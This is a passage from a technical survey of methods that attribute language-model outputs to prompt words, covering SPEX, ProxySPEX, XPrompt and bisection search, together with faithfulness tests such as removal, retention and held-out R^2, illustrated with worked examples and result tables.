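| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
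| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beat the additive methods at every length, though by only 0.04 for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. Faith-Banzhaf did as well or slightly better on several of the shorter texts, so SPEX's main advantage is that it still works on longer ones. Its near-perfect result for the shortest reviews means little, because for texts of up to 14 words its budget exceeds the number of possible masks, and testing every mask would take fewer model evaluations.

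The results are weaker on the generative tasks than on the classifier. On DROP and longer HotpotQA prompts, a third to a half of the variance remains unexplained even after tens of thousands of calls. This remainder could come from larger sets of words, many small coefficients, or noise.

Kang and colleagues also removed the units that each method ranked most influential. For texts of 32 to 63 units, removing those chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by any other method on DROP and HotpotQA, and about as much as using pairwise interaction indices on the film reviews. On longer texts, SPEX beat the additive methods. They then compared SPEX's ten strongest interactions on HotpotQA with the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. These interactions matched the marked sentences better than those from Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did, and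 SPEX needed fewer masks. In one prompt of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest set of three was exactly the three marked sentences.

### A trolley problem for GPT-4o mini

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever has no benefit and might strain the muscles of the person pulling it. The model was asked whether the statement that one should not pull the lever is true or false, and it answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

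The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores and suggested that the sentence about muscle strain helped. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original puzzle, in which many people would pull the lever. Kang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original.

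The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on GPT-4o mini, for example by replacing "trolley" with "cart". They came closer to a test with Llama-3.2, which answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. For that model, SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the sentence about strain, although that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent. This supports the finding about the sentence as a whole, but not any particular interaction within it.

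### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to random masks

ProxySPEX uses ordinary random masks and looks for the coefficients afterwards. It has four steps.

1. Draw random masks that keep each word with probability one half, and run the language model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree splits the masks by whether they keep a certain word, splits each group again by another word, and predicts one number for each final group. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous trees left.
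3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which takes no further model calls.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, and re-estimate them by regression on the original outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The calculation in step 3 starts at the ends of a tree and works back to the first split. Suppose a split separates masks that remove word $i$ from masks that keep it, and the two branches have coefficients $F_{\text{out}}$ and $F_{\text{in}}$. For every set $T$ without $i$, the coefficients of the combined tree are

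$$F(T) = \frac{F_{\text{out}}(T) + F_{\text{in}}(T)}{2}, \qquad F(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{F_{\text{out}}(T) - F_{\text{in}}(T)}{2}.$$

A tree for "never fails" can split first on "never" and then on "fails". Without "never", the scores are 0 and −3, so the branch has a constant of −1.5 and a coefficient of 1.5 for "fails". With "never", the scores are −1 and 2, so the constant is 0.5 and the coefficient for "fails" is −1.5. Combining the branches gives a constant of $(-1.5 + 0.5)/2 = -0.5$ and coefficients of $(-1.5 - 0.5)/2 = -1$ for "never", 0 for "fails", and $(1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5$ for the pair, matching the direct calculation.

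### The hierarchy assumption

Trees find interactions by splitting on one word at a time. At each split, the fitting procedure picks the word that most improves the predictions at that point, without considering later splits. Splitting the four "never fails" scores on "fails" first would not improve the predictions, because the average score is −0.5 with or without it. Splitting on "never" does improve them, and "fails" then becomes useful within each branch. The procedure finds the pair only because "never" has an effect of its own.

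Butler and colleagues therefore assume that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set of words has a large coefficient, smaller sets within it do too. To test this, they took the sets of words with the $k$ largest coefficients in a model and removed one word at a time from each. The direct subset rate is the average share of these smaller sets that also have one of the $k$ largest coefficients. The empty set has no words to remove, so it counts as 1.

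In the "never fails" example, only the empty set, "never" and the pair have nonzero coefficients. Removing "never" from its own set leaves the empty set, which has a nonzero coefficient. Removing a word from the pair leaves either "never", which also has one, or "fails", which does not. The rate is $(1 + 1 + 0.5)/3$, or 83 percent.

Butler and colleagues measured the rate on 20 examples from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and matching images with captions, using SPEX with enough masks to explain over 90 percent of the variance. The rate was above 80 percent for every $k$ they tried. They also measured the share of large coefficients whose word sets can be built from the empty set by adding one word at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. That share was close to 100 percent.

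These figures support the assumption, but sets of one word raise them automatically, because removing the only word leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. If the 100 largest coefficients were the constant, 60 single words and 39 pairs containing none of those words, the rate would still be 61 percent. Also, neither of the two models generates text. For models that do, the evidence is indirect and comes from how well ProxySPEX predicts their outputs.

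### A prompt that breaks the hierarchy

Suppose a 100-sentence prompt begins by saying that a coin shows heads. Five later sentences each report that someone turned the coin over, and the last sentence asks which side is up. For simplicity, the masks never remove the first or last sentence. Suppose also that the model tracks the coin correctly, and its log-odds for "heads" are 4 when the mask keeps an even number of the five sentences and −4 when it keeps an odd number.

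The only nonzero Fourier coefficient is then 4, for the set of all five sentences, so the direct subset rate is zero. If any four of the five are fixed, the average output over the remaining masks is still zero. A tree therefore improves its predictions only after it has split on all five, and it could find the first four among so many other sentences only by luck.

An additive regression also gives each of the five sentences a score of zero, however many masks it uses. SPEX should find the set easily, because the set's coefficient is alone in its bin and five units is just within the code's limit. Leave-one-out also does well, because the full prompt has five turns and removing any one of the five sentences changes the log-odds from −4 to 4. Changing one unit at a time can therefore reveal an influence that averages out over random masks.

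Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with artificial functions. Boosted trees did badly on a function with coefficients only for ten random sets of five inputs. On another function, which also had coefficients for all the smaller sets within the ten, boosted trees clearly outperformed LASSO, random forests and neural networks.

Repetition is a problem for sparsity but fits the hierarchy perfectly, because every set of copies has the same coefficient. But when there are many copies, ProxySPEX, like ContextCite, rarely draws a mask that removes all of them.

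### What ProxySPEX costs and how it performed

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ masks. For 100 words, $n \log_2 n$ is about 664, so this means roughly 1,330 to 5,320 calls, or between 22 minutes and an hour and a half at one call per second. Leave-one-out needs 101 calls for the same 100 words. The $n \log_2 n$ rule is a rough guide from the theory of sparse signals, and Butler and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees success.

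They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses, on four tasks.

| Task | Examples | Units per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama |
| Images with captions | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The paper's main text lists two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, but the appendix lists a single 3-billion-parameter version, so it is unclear how large the tested models were.

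On average, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15 to 25 percent higher than LASSO's, depending on the number of masks. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, as one would expect if interactions account for the rest of the variance, while ProxySPEX kept improving. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls to the model. Running time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

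SPEX did poorly with these smaller budgets and only caught up with LASSO near the top of the range. Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beat additive methods even with few masks, so whether it does seems to depend on the texts and the model. The small budgets also put SPEX at a disadvantage, since the largest one for a HotpotQA prompt of 100 sentences was about a sixth of what SPEX uses in its standard setting.

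In the removal test, with $8n \log_2 n$ masks, removing the units ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those LASSO selected. SPEX did better than LASSO on the film reviews but worse on the other three tasks. So an additive regression is the safer choice with a few hundred calls or fewer, and SPEX is worth considering mainly when making many calls is practical or when there is reason to expect interactions without a hierarchy.

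### Successors and outside tests

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, object that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. Calculating the Fourier coefficients can also be slow, since a tree with ten levels of splits can have up to $4^{10}$ (about a million). Discarding most of them reduces accuracy.

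Their method, ProxySHAP, fits trees in the same way but calculates interaction scores directly from the ends of the branches, which is much faster for deep trees. It can then correct the scores using the trees' errors on the sampled masks. For interactions of up to $k$ of the $n$ units, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only when $n$ is below 30 or the number of masks is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For sets of up to three words in a 100-word prompt, that means far more than 10,000 masks. With fewer masks, the correction can add more noise than it removes.

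ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. This comparison is also a partial outside test of ProxySPEX, although two of the six researchers who ran it had worked with ProxySPEX's developers on the Shapley estimator described by Fumagalli and colleagues. It provides little evidence about long prompts, because the text benchmark uses film review excerpts of only 14 words. The excerpts are this short because measuring the errors requires the exact answer, which means testing all $2^{14}$ masks.

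OddSHAP, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses ProxySPEX to choose promising sets with an odd number of words, then estimates Shapley values with a regression that includes those sets. With about 100 masks per input, it had the best average rank of 11 methods on eight benchmarks. On the 14-token text benchmark, the uncorrected trees had almost five times the average squared error of an additive regression designed for Shapley values. Trees that predict outputs well therefore do not necessarily give good scores for single words, at least for short texts.

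*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX to find interactions between columns of data tables. This shows that the method is practical outside its original setting, but it does not test the method on language.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) assesses SPEX on HotpotQA and credits it with a 20 percent gain in faithfulness over additive methods. It adds that researchers still find complex interactions between words or phrases hard to interpret, a problem that Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues also acknowledge. A reader can easily understand that "never" reverses "fails", but a list of 200 coefficients, some for sets of four or five words, needs much more work before it explains anything.

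## Searching for the set of words whose removal changes the output most

Someone who wants to know which few words a reply depends on can search for the $k$ words whose joint removal makes the original reply least likely. They may not need a score for every word or a list of 200 interactions. Because the search compares whole sets, it can in principle find words that are redundant with each other. In the doctor and patient example, removing either word lowers the log-probability by 1 and removing both lowers it by 20, so the best set of two is "doctor" and "patient".

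The word whose removal changes the output most may not belong to the pair whose removal changes it most. Suppose removing "his" lowers the output's log-probability by 2, more than removing any other single word, but the best pair doesn't include "his". Picking the strongest word first and then adding the next strongest would miss that pair. Trying every set would find it, but testing all the sets of three words in a 100-word prompt takes almost two days at one call per second.

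### XPrompt

XPrompt, by Chang and colleagues, looks for a good set without trying them all. The conference version of the paper, *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), renames the method. Let $z_i$ be 0 if token $i$ is masked and 1 if it stays, and let $z \odot X$ be the prompt after masking. The objective is

$$\max_{z \in \{0,1\}^n} \; p(Y \mid X) - p(Y \mid z \odot X), \qquad \text{with exactly } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ equal to } 0.$$

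The first term is the same for every mask, so the task is to find the mask that makes the original reply $Y$ least likely. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Start with every $z_i = 1$ and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to each $z_i$. Its absolute value $g_i$ shows how steeply the reply's probability changes as token $i$ begins to fade from the prompt.
2. Mask the $k$ tokens with the largest $g_i$.
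3. Draw one unmasked token and one masked token at random, favouring large $g_i$ in both draws.
4. Swap them, so that the first is masked and the second returns, and run the model. Keep the swap if the probability of $Y$ falls, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

Step 1 needs a backward pass through the network, so XPrompt requires an open model. Each swap then takes one ordinary run.

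Since $g_i$ has no sign, the starting set may include tokens whose removal makes the reply more likely, and only a later swap can restore them. Oddly, step 3 tends to restore the masked token with the largest gradient, which will often be one that should stay masked. Step 4 rejects such a swap, but the run is wasted.

Chang and colleagues measured how much the gradient helps by removing it from either the start or the draws. After one iteration, the log-probability of the original reply was −42.4 with the gradient-based start and −33.9 without it. After 50 iterations, it was −69.4 with the full method, −66.4 without the gradient-based start, and −67.5 without the gradient in the draws. The full method passed −66.4 between iterations 30 and 40, so the gradient-based start saves perhaps 10 to 20 iterations out of 50. The same swaps should therefore work through an interface that returns the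 log-probability of a fixed reply, with some extra iterations. Chang and colleagues didn't remove both uses of the gradient at once, so the number of extra iterations needed without either is unknown.

### How the search can get stuck

Chang and colleagues prove that, given enough iterations, the search ends at a set that no single swap can improve. This guarantee is weak for redundant words, because finding them may take two swaps, the first of which reduces the change in output. Suppose that $k = 2$, that removing "story" lowers the log-probability by 1.5, and that the effects of unrelated words add up.

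| Masked words | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| "his" and "story" | 3.5 |
| "his" and "doctor" | 3 |
| "story" and "doctor" | 2.5 |
| "doctor" and "patient" | 20 |

A search that starts with "his" and "story" also ends with them, because swapping in "doctor" or "patient" gives a fall of at most 3 and step 4 rejects the swap. The search may well start with this pair, since the gradient describes small changes to the full prompt, where "doctor" and "patient" can still substitute for each other.

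Choosing a larger $k$ can help. With $k = 3$, the third word in the set might be one with no effect, such as "about". Swapping it for "doctor" increases the fall in the output from 3.5 to 4.5, and then swapping "story" for "patient" increases it to 22.

The search may also stop before it reaches a set that no swap can improve. With $k = 3$, a 100-token prompt allows $3 \times 97 = 291$ swaps from a given set, and 50 iterations can try only a fraction of them. When Chang and colleagues stopped at 50 iterations, the log-probability was still falling by about 2 every ten iterations.

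The user has to choose $k$ without knowing how many words matter. With $k = 3$, the search cannot detect a request that the prompt makes in five places, because at least two of them remain. If only one word matters, the search still selects two others that contribute little. Restoring the $k$ words one at a time would show which of them the effect depends on, but would take $k$ more runs.

### Results on LLaMA-2 and Vicuna

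Chang and colleagues tested the method with $k = 3$ on two older models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They used about 110 prompts from each of three sources: Alpaca, a set of general instructions; tldr_news, a technology newsletter for which the model writes headlines; and MHC, questions to mental health counsellors. They compared XPrompt with Captum's leave-one-out scores, random tokens, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

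The probability ratio in the table is $\left(p(Y \mid z \odot X)/p(Y \mid X)\right)^{1/m}$ for a reply of $m$ tokens. This is the average factor by which masking changes the probability of each reply token. Similarity compares the embedding of the original reply with that of a new reply to the masked prompt. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Model and prompts | Ratio, random | Ratio, integrated gradients | Ratio, Captum | Ratio, XPrompt | Similarity, Captum | Similarity, XPrompt |
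|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, Alpaca | 0.842 | 0.726 | 0.602 | 0.549 | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| LLaMA-2, tldr_news | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.910 | 0.604 | 0.900 | 0.841 |
| LLaMA-2, MHC | 0.958 | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.701 | 0.663 | 0.602 |
| Vicuna, Alpaca | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.649 | 0.639 |
| Vicuna, tldr_news | 0.891 | 0.821 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.775 | 0.772 |
| Vicuna, MHC | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.811 | 0.783 | 0.627 | 0.620 |

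XPrompt has the best value in every row, but the ratio is a rescaled version of the quantity XPrompt minimizes. It tries many sets of words and keeps the one that makes the reply least likely, so it should score best on that measure. The same applies to the paper's KL divergence, which also depends on how likely the reply is before and after masking.

The new replies are better evidence, because XPrompt never uses them. On LLaMA-2, similarity is 0.04 to 0.06 lower for XPrompt than for Captum. On Vicuna the gap is only 0.003 to 0.010, which could easily be chance with about a hundred prompts per source. Vicuna's scores on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, are also close for the counselling questions, at 0.575 for XPrompt and 0.579 for Captum. XPrompt has a clearer lead on Vicuna only for the Alpaca prompts, with a BLEU score of 0.433 against Captum's 0.466.

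Chang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna is worse at inferring a masked word from the rest of the prompt, which would leave less redundancy for a joint search to exploit. That may be part of the reason, but the newsletter results look strange. On LLaMA-2, Captum's tokens had a ratio of 0.910, barely better than random tokens and worse than the 0.899 for tokens chosen by average attention weight. On Vicuna, with prompts from the same source, Captum's ratio was 0.376. XPrompt's largest lead comes from the LLaMA-2 newsletter test, so it would be worth checking whether something other than redundancy explains Captum's poor result there.

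In one prompt about getting a book published, the words "publishing" and "publish" were redundant. Masking either one left the reply much the same, but masking both changed it substantially.

### Why Captum took so much longer

XPrompt took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2. Captum took 1,170 seconds on Alpaca, 1,728 on tldr_news and 1,807 on MHC, or 77 to 125 times as long. Most of this difference probably comes from how Captum computed the probability of a reply rather than from the search.

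A transformer computes a next-token distribution at every position, so a single run on the prompt followed by the reply gives the probability of every reply token. *Computing log probability of an arbitrary sequence given another sequence*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, contains a short program that does this. Captum instead ran the model once for each token of the reply, as shown by an error message a user posted in *Trying to explain Zephyr generative LLM*, on the PyTorch forum. With this loop, leave-one-out on a prompt of 50 tokens and a reply of 300 takes $51 \times 300 = 15{,}300$ runs instead of 51.

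Chang and colleagues mention that Captum works through the reply token by token, but they still present the times as evidence for their search. If XPrompt's 15 seconds covered 50 swaps, each run took about 0.3 seconds. Leave-one-out with one run per masked prompt would then also have taken about 15 seconds on a 50-token prompt, and more than two minutes on the longest prompt in the study, which was nearly ten times that length. XPrompt's time does not grow with the number of tokens to test, so it has an advantage on long prompts, provided a fixed number of swaps is enough for them.

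The gap may also be smaller with newer software. Captum's current documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, lists an option to use cached outputs, which is on by default and should avoid much of the repeated work.

### Searching for the words to keep

Some earlier methods looked for a small set of words that is enough to preserve the output. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word estimated to be least important, often using gradients, as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

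When words interact, the smallest set of words that preserves the reply can differ from the smallest set whose removal changes it. If either "doctor" or "patient" is enough to produce the reply, keeping one preserves it, but both must be removed to change it. If both words are necessary, both must be kept, but removing either one changes the reply. In the first case, input reduction might discard "doctor" and end with "patient", without showing that "doctor" would have worked just as well.

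The reduced inputs are also often uninformative. People were less accurate on the reduced texts, while the models kept their original predictions. The paper attributes this to the models' overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that image classifiers also made confident predictions with 95 percent of an image masked, even though the remaining pixels meant nothing to a human viewer. The parts of an input that are enough for a prediction on their own may reveal little about what the model used in the full input. XPrompt is less prone to this problem because it masks only a few tokens.

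Anchors, a 2018 method from the developers of LIME, is stricter. It requires the chosen words to preserve the prediction with high probability, for example 95 percent, while the other words vary at random. This rules out sets that preserve the prediction only when the other words are blanked out. But estimating the probability takes many model runs for each candidate set, and for a long generated reply the user must first decide what counts as the same output.

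### A search that needs only sampled text

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, use a classifier to score the model's replies for some property, such as negative sentiment, and look for words whose masking brings the score below a threshold. Their method uses neither gradients nor a fixed $k$. When they masked "horrible" in "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the average sentiment of GPT-2's stories rose from below zero to above it.

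The PCE-1 algorithm replaces each word in turn with underscores and samples several replies. Any single word whose replacement brings the score below the threshold is an explanation. PCE-1 then combines the remaining words into pairs, threes and so on, trying the most promising sets of each size first. Once a set qualifies as an explanation, PCE-1 skips all larger sets that contain it. The search ends after five explanations or 60 seconds.

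Goethals and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Explanations for politically slanted or toxic replies averaged 1.04 to 1.15 words, so a single word was usually enough. In the sentiment study, which removed whole sentences instead of words, explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences. These averages probably understate how often words matter in combination, because the algorithm tests single words first and may reach its limit before it tests larger sets.

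Sampling noise can also produce false explanations. In the political study, PCE-1 drew ten replies per masked prompt and accepted a set of words if fewer than five of the replies leaned right. If a headline's replies lean right 80 percent of the time, a set that has no effect would still have about a 0.6 percent chance of passing this test. A ten-word headline has 175 sets of one, two or three words, so testing them all would produce about one false explanation on average. If the replies lean right only 60 percent of the time, each ineffective set has a 17 percent chance of passing. Drawing fresh replies for each set that passes would remove most of these errors with little extra computation.

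### When bisection finds the set quickly

PCE-1 tests sets more or less one by one. Bisection is much faster, but it only works if the original output disappears exactly when all the words of some set $K$ are missing, whatever else is missing. It halves the number of candidates with each call. Restoring words one at a time relies on the same condition and takes about $n$ calls.

A 1,000-word prompt might ask for French at word 200 and again at word 800, similar to the prompt on which the search by chunks failed. The model replies in French unless both requests are removed.

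1. Mask words 1 to 500. The reply is still in French, so the last word of $K$ comes after word 500.
2. Mask words 1 to 750. The reply is again in French, so the last word comes after word 750.
3. Mask words 1 to 875. The reply is in English, so the last word is between 751 and 875.
4. Continue halving. After ten calls in total, only word 800 is left.
5. Keep word 800 masked and repeat the search on the words before it. The reply turns English as soon as the mask reaches word 200, which takes up to ten more calls to locate.

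Finding $k$ words among $n$ takes about $k \log_2 n$ calls, here 20. No method that relies on yes-or-no answers could do much better, because telling apart the 499,500 possible pairs of words takes at least 19 answers. The user does not need to know $k$ in advance, because after finding each word, one extra call with only the words found so far masked shows whether the set is complete.

Real prompts break the condition in several ways. Masking half of a prompt may remove the question, so the original reply disappears whether or not the words of interest are masked. The probability of a reply also usually falls gradually as more words are masked. If the output counts as lost once that probability drops below a threshold, bisection finds whichever word pushes it below the threshold, and a different word order could give a different answer. Masking more words can also restore the original output,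 as with "never fails".

Randomness in the replies can also make the search fail, because one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half and it cannot backtrack. If each call gives a wrong answer 5 percent of the time, all 20 calls are right in only 36 percent of searches.

Bisection is most promising for a property that is either present or absent and survives heavy masking, such as the language of the reply. The user can also keep the question fixed and search only the surrounding text. The user can check the resulting set of $k$ words with $k + 1$ further calls. The first call masks only those words, and each of the others restores one of them while the rest stay masked. If the property disappears in the first call and returns in all the others, every word in the set is necessary for the joint effect, even if the prompt violated the condition during the search.

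## How to check whether the scores are right

Attribution methods often rank the words of a prompt differently, and there is usually no known correct ranking to check them against. Running the model without particular words shows the effect of removing them, but a long prompt has too many combinations to test them all. Even complete measurements would not settle how to divide the credit between words that work together. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare the scores with something easier to measure, such as the effect of deleting the top-ranked words.

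### Removing the highest-ranked words

The most common test removes the $k$ highest-ranked words, $T_k$, and measures how far the output falls:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k).$$

A large fall after removing the chosen words may mean that the reply depended on them, or only that the model performs badly on damaged text. In the second case, removing random words would do just as much harm. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares the chosen words with 50 random sets of the same size and reports a win rate, the share of random sets that the chosen set beats.

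This control changes many verdicts. In 120 tests on the steps of models' written reasoning, the raw score and the win rate disagreed 53 times, and in 49 of those cases only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a sentiment task, removing the chosen steps gave an excellent-looking raw score of 0.86, but the chosen steps beat only 20 percent of the random sets.

A small fall is ambiguous too. If a passage says that Normandy is in France, deleting "France" may leave the answer unchanged because the model learned the fact in training. In tests on biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing sentences had a limited effect whichever attribution method chose them, and attributes this to what the model already knew. The prompt and the model's memory are redundant in such cases,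 and changing the prompt can't remove the fact from memory.

### How a removal test can punish a correct ranking

Suppose again that removing either "doctor" or "patient" lowers the log-probability of the reply by 1, and removing both lowers it by 20. Removing "his" lowers it by 2 and removing "story" lowers it by 1.5, regardless of which other words are removed. Shapley values rank "doctor" and "patient" first, with 10 each, while leave-one-out ranks "his" and "story" first. The table shows the total fall in log-probability after each removal, for both orders.

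| Words removed | Shapley order: doctor, patient, his, story | Leave-one-out order: his, story, doctor, patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

If a test removes only one word, the leave-one-out ranking scores higher, although it misses the pair that matters most. From the second removal on, the Shapley ranking scores far higher. The problem gets worse with more copies. If the same request appears in five places in a prompt, a ranking that correctly puts all five first shows no effect until the fifth removal, and many tests stop earlier.

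Putting each word back before removing the next is even worse. The test then compares the Shapley values (10, 10, 2 and 1.5) with the effects of single deletions (1, 1, 2 and 1.5). Their correlation is −0.89, so a good explanation looks worse than random numbers.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output and passes credit backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each step. It takes one forward and one backward pass, so it could replace leave-one-out with less computation if the two agreed.

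One reason they disagree is multiplication, which transformers use when they combine attention weights with value vectors. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

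The softmax is another source of disagreement. AttnLRP approximates it with a straight line around the current attention scores, which works poorly for a change as large as removing a word. An older variant, CP-LRP, instead treats the attention weights as constants and passes credit only through the value vectors. For a BERT model that classified short film reviews, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26.

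These correlations are weak evidence that LRP is wrong. You et al. also removed words cumulatively, first starting with the most important and then starting with the least important, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap indicates better scores.

| Method | Gap, short reviews | Gap, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |

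On the longer reviews, leave-one-out did less than half as well as the methods it was meant to check. We would expect this if several phrases in a long review express the same opinion. Leave-one-out is a sound reference for the effect of a single deletion, but a method that disagrees with it may be better at finding words that matter jointly.

### Keeping only the highest-ranked words

The opposite test keeps the top words and removes everything else. Basu and Chakraborty measure how much of the original output survives:

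$$\text{retention} = \frac{v(T_k) - v(\emptyset)}{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}.$$

A retention of 1 means the top words preserve the output completely, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with an empty text it is 0.50. Retention is therefore $0.22/0.28$, or 0.79. If random words from other reviews fill the gaps, the probability is 0.61 and retention falls to 0.39.

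The differences were equally large in real tests, which used attention and gradient scores on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, Llama-3.2 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The words with the most attention beat 86.4 percent of random sets of words when the test deleted the other words, but only 42.6 percent when it replaced them. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the attention result passed the threshold for positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the more favourable result, so neither method is always stricter.

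With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random sets. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", but half of them had win rates between 45 and 50 percent, only slightly below chance.

Redundancy distorts this test as well. In the doctor example, keeping only "doctor" and "patient" gives a log-probability of −13.5, while keeping "doctor" and "his" gives −12.5. The second pair scores higher because "patient" adds little when "doctor" is already present. A good result shows that the chosen words are enough, but other words may have been just as good.

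### Tests that use the size of the scores

Both tests above use only the ranking. Softer versions keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score $s_i$ and otherwise set it to zero. If $H_{\text{keep}}$ is the Hellinger distance between the new and the original next-token distribution, and $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0},$$

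where $H_{\text{remove}}$ comes from removing each token with probability $s_i$ instead of keeping it.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these tests favour methods with high average scores. For example, a useless method that gives every token 0.9 keeps 90 percent of the prompt in the sufficiency test and removes 90 percent in the comprehensiveness test, so it should do well on both. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added these two measures together to get the faithfulness scores on which Noiser had a large lead. Part of that lead could come from Noiser giving tokens higher scores on average, unless they gave every method's scores the same average.

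Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 become 0.9 and 0.3, which raises their average from 0.45 to 0.6. The ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Under this test, their own gradient method did well on comprehensiveness for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the model still processes embeddings of zeros.

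### Predicting the output under new masks

A surrogate also predicts outputs for combinations of words that nobody has tested yet. We can draw new random masks, run the model on them and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \left(v(S) - g(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S \left(v(S) - \bar v\right)^2},$$

where $g(S)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average output over the new masks. A perfect surrogate gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. The test checks many combinations at once, whereas a removal test checks only a few, and it is how Kang and colleagues evaluated SPEX.

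The result depends heavily on which masks the test uses. In the doctor example, the additive fit that weights all masks equally is off by 4.5 on every output. A surrogate built from the leave-one-out scores is off by 18 when both words are missing and exact otherwise.

| Masks used in the test | $R^2$, additive fit | $R^2$, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Each word missing half of the time | 0.71 | −0.15 |
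| Each word missing a tenth of the time | −4.0 | 0.20 |

So the surrogate that looks better under heavy masking looks much worse under light masking. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about infidelity, another measure that compares predicted and actual changes. Low infidelity means that an explanation is faithful under one distribution of perturbations, but it may be little evidence of faithfulness under others. Someone who wants to edit a word or two of a prompt should test the scores on masks that remove a word or two.

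### Agreement with human-marked evidence

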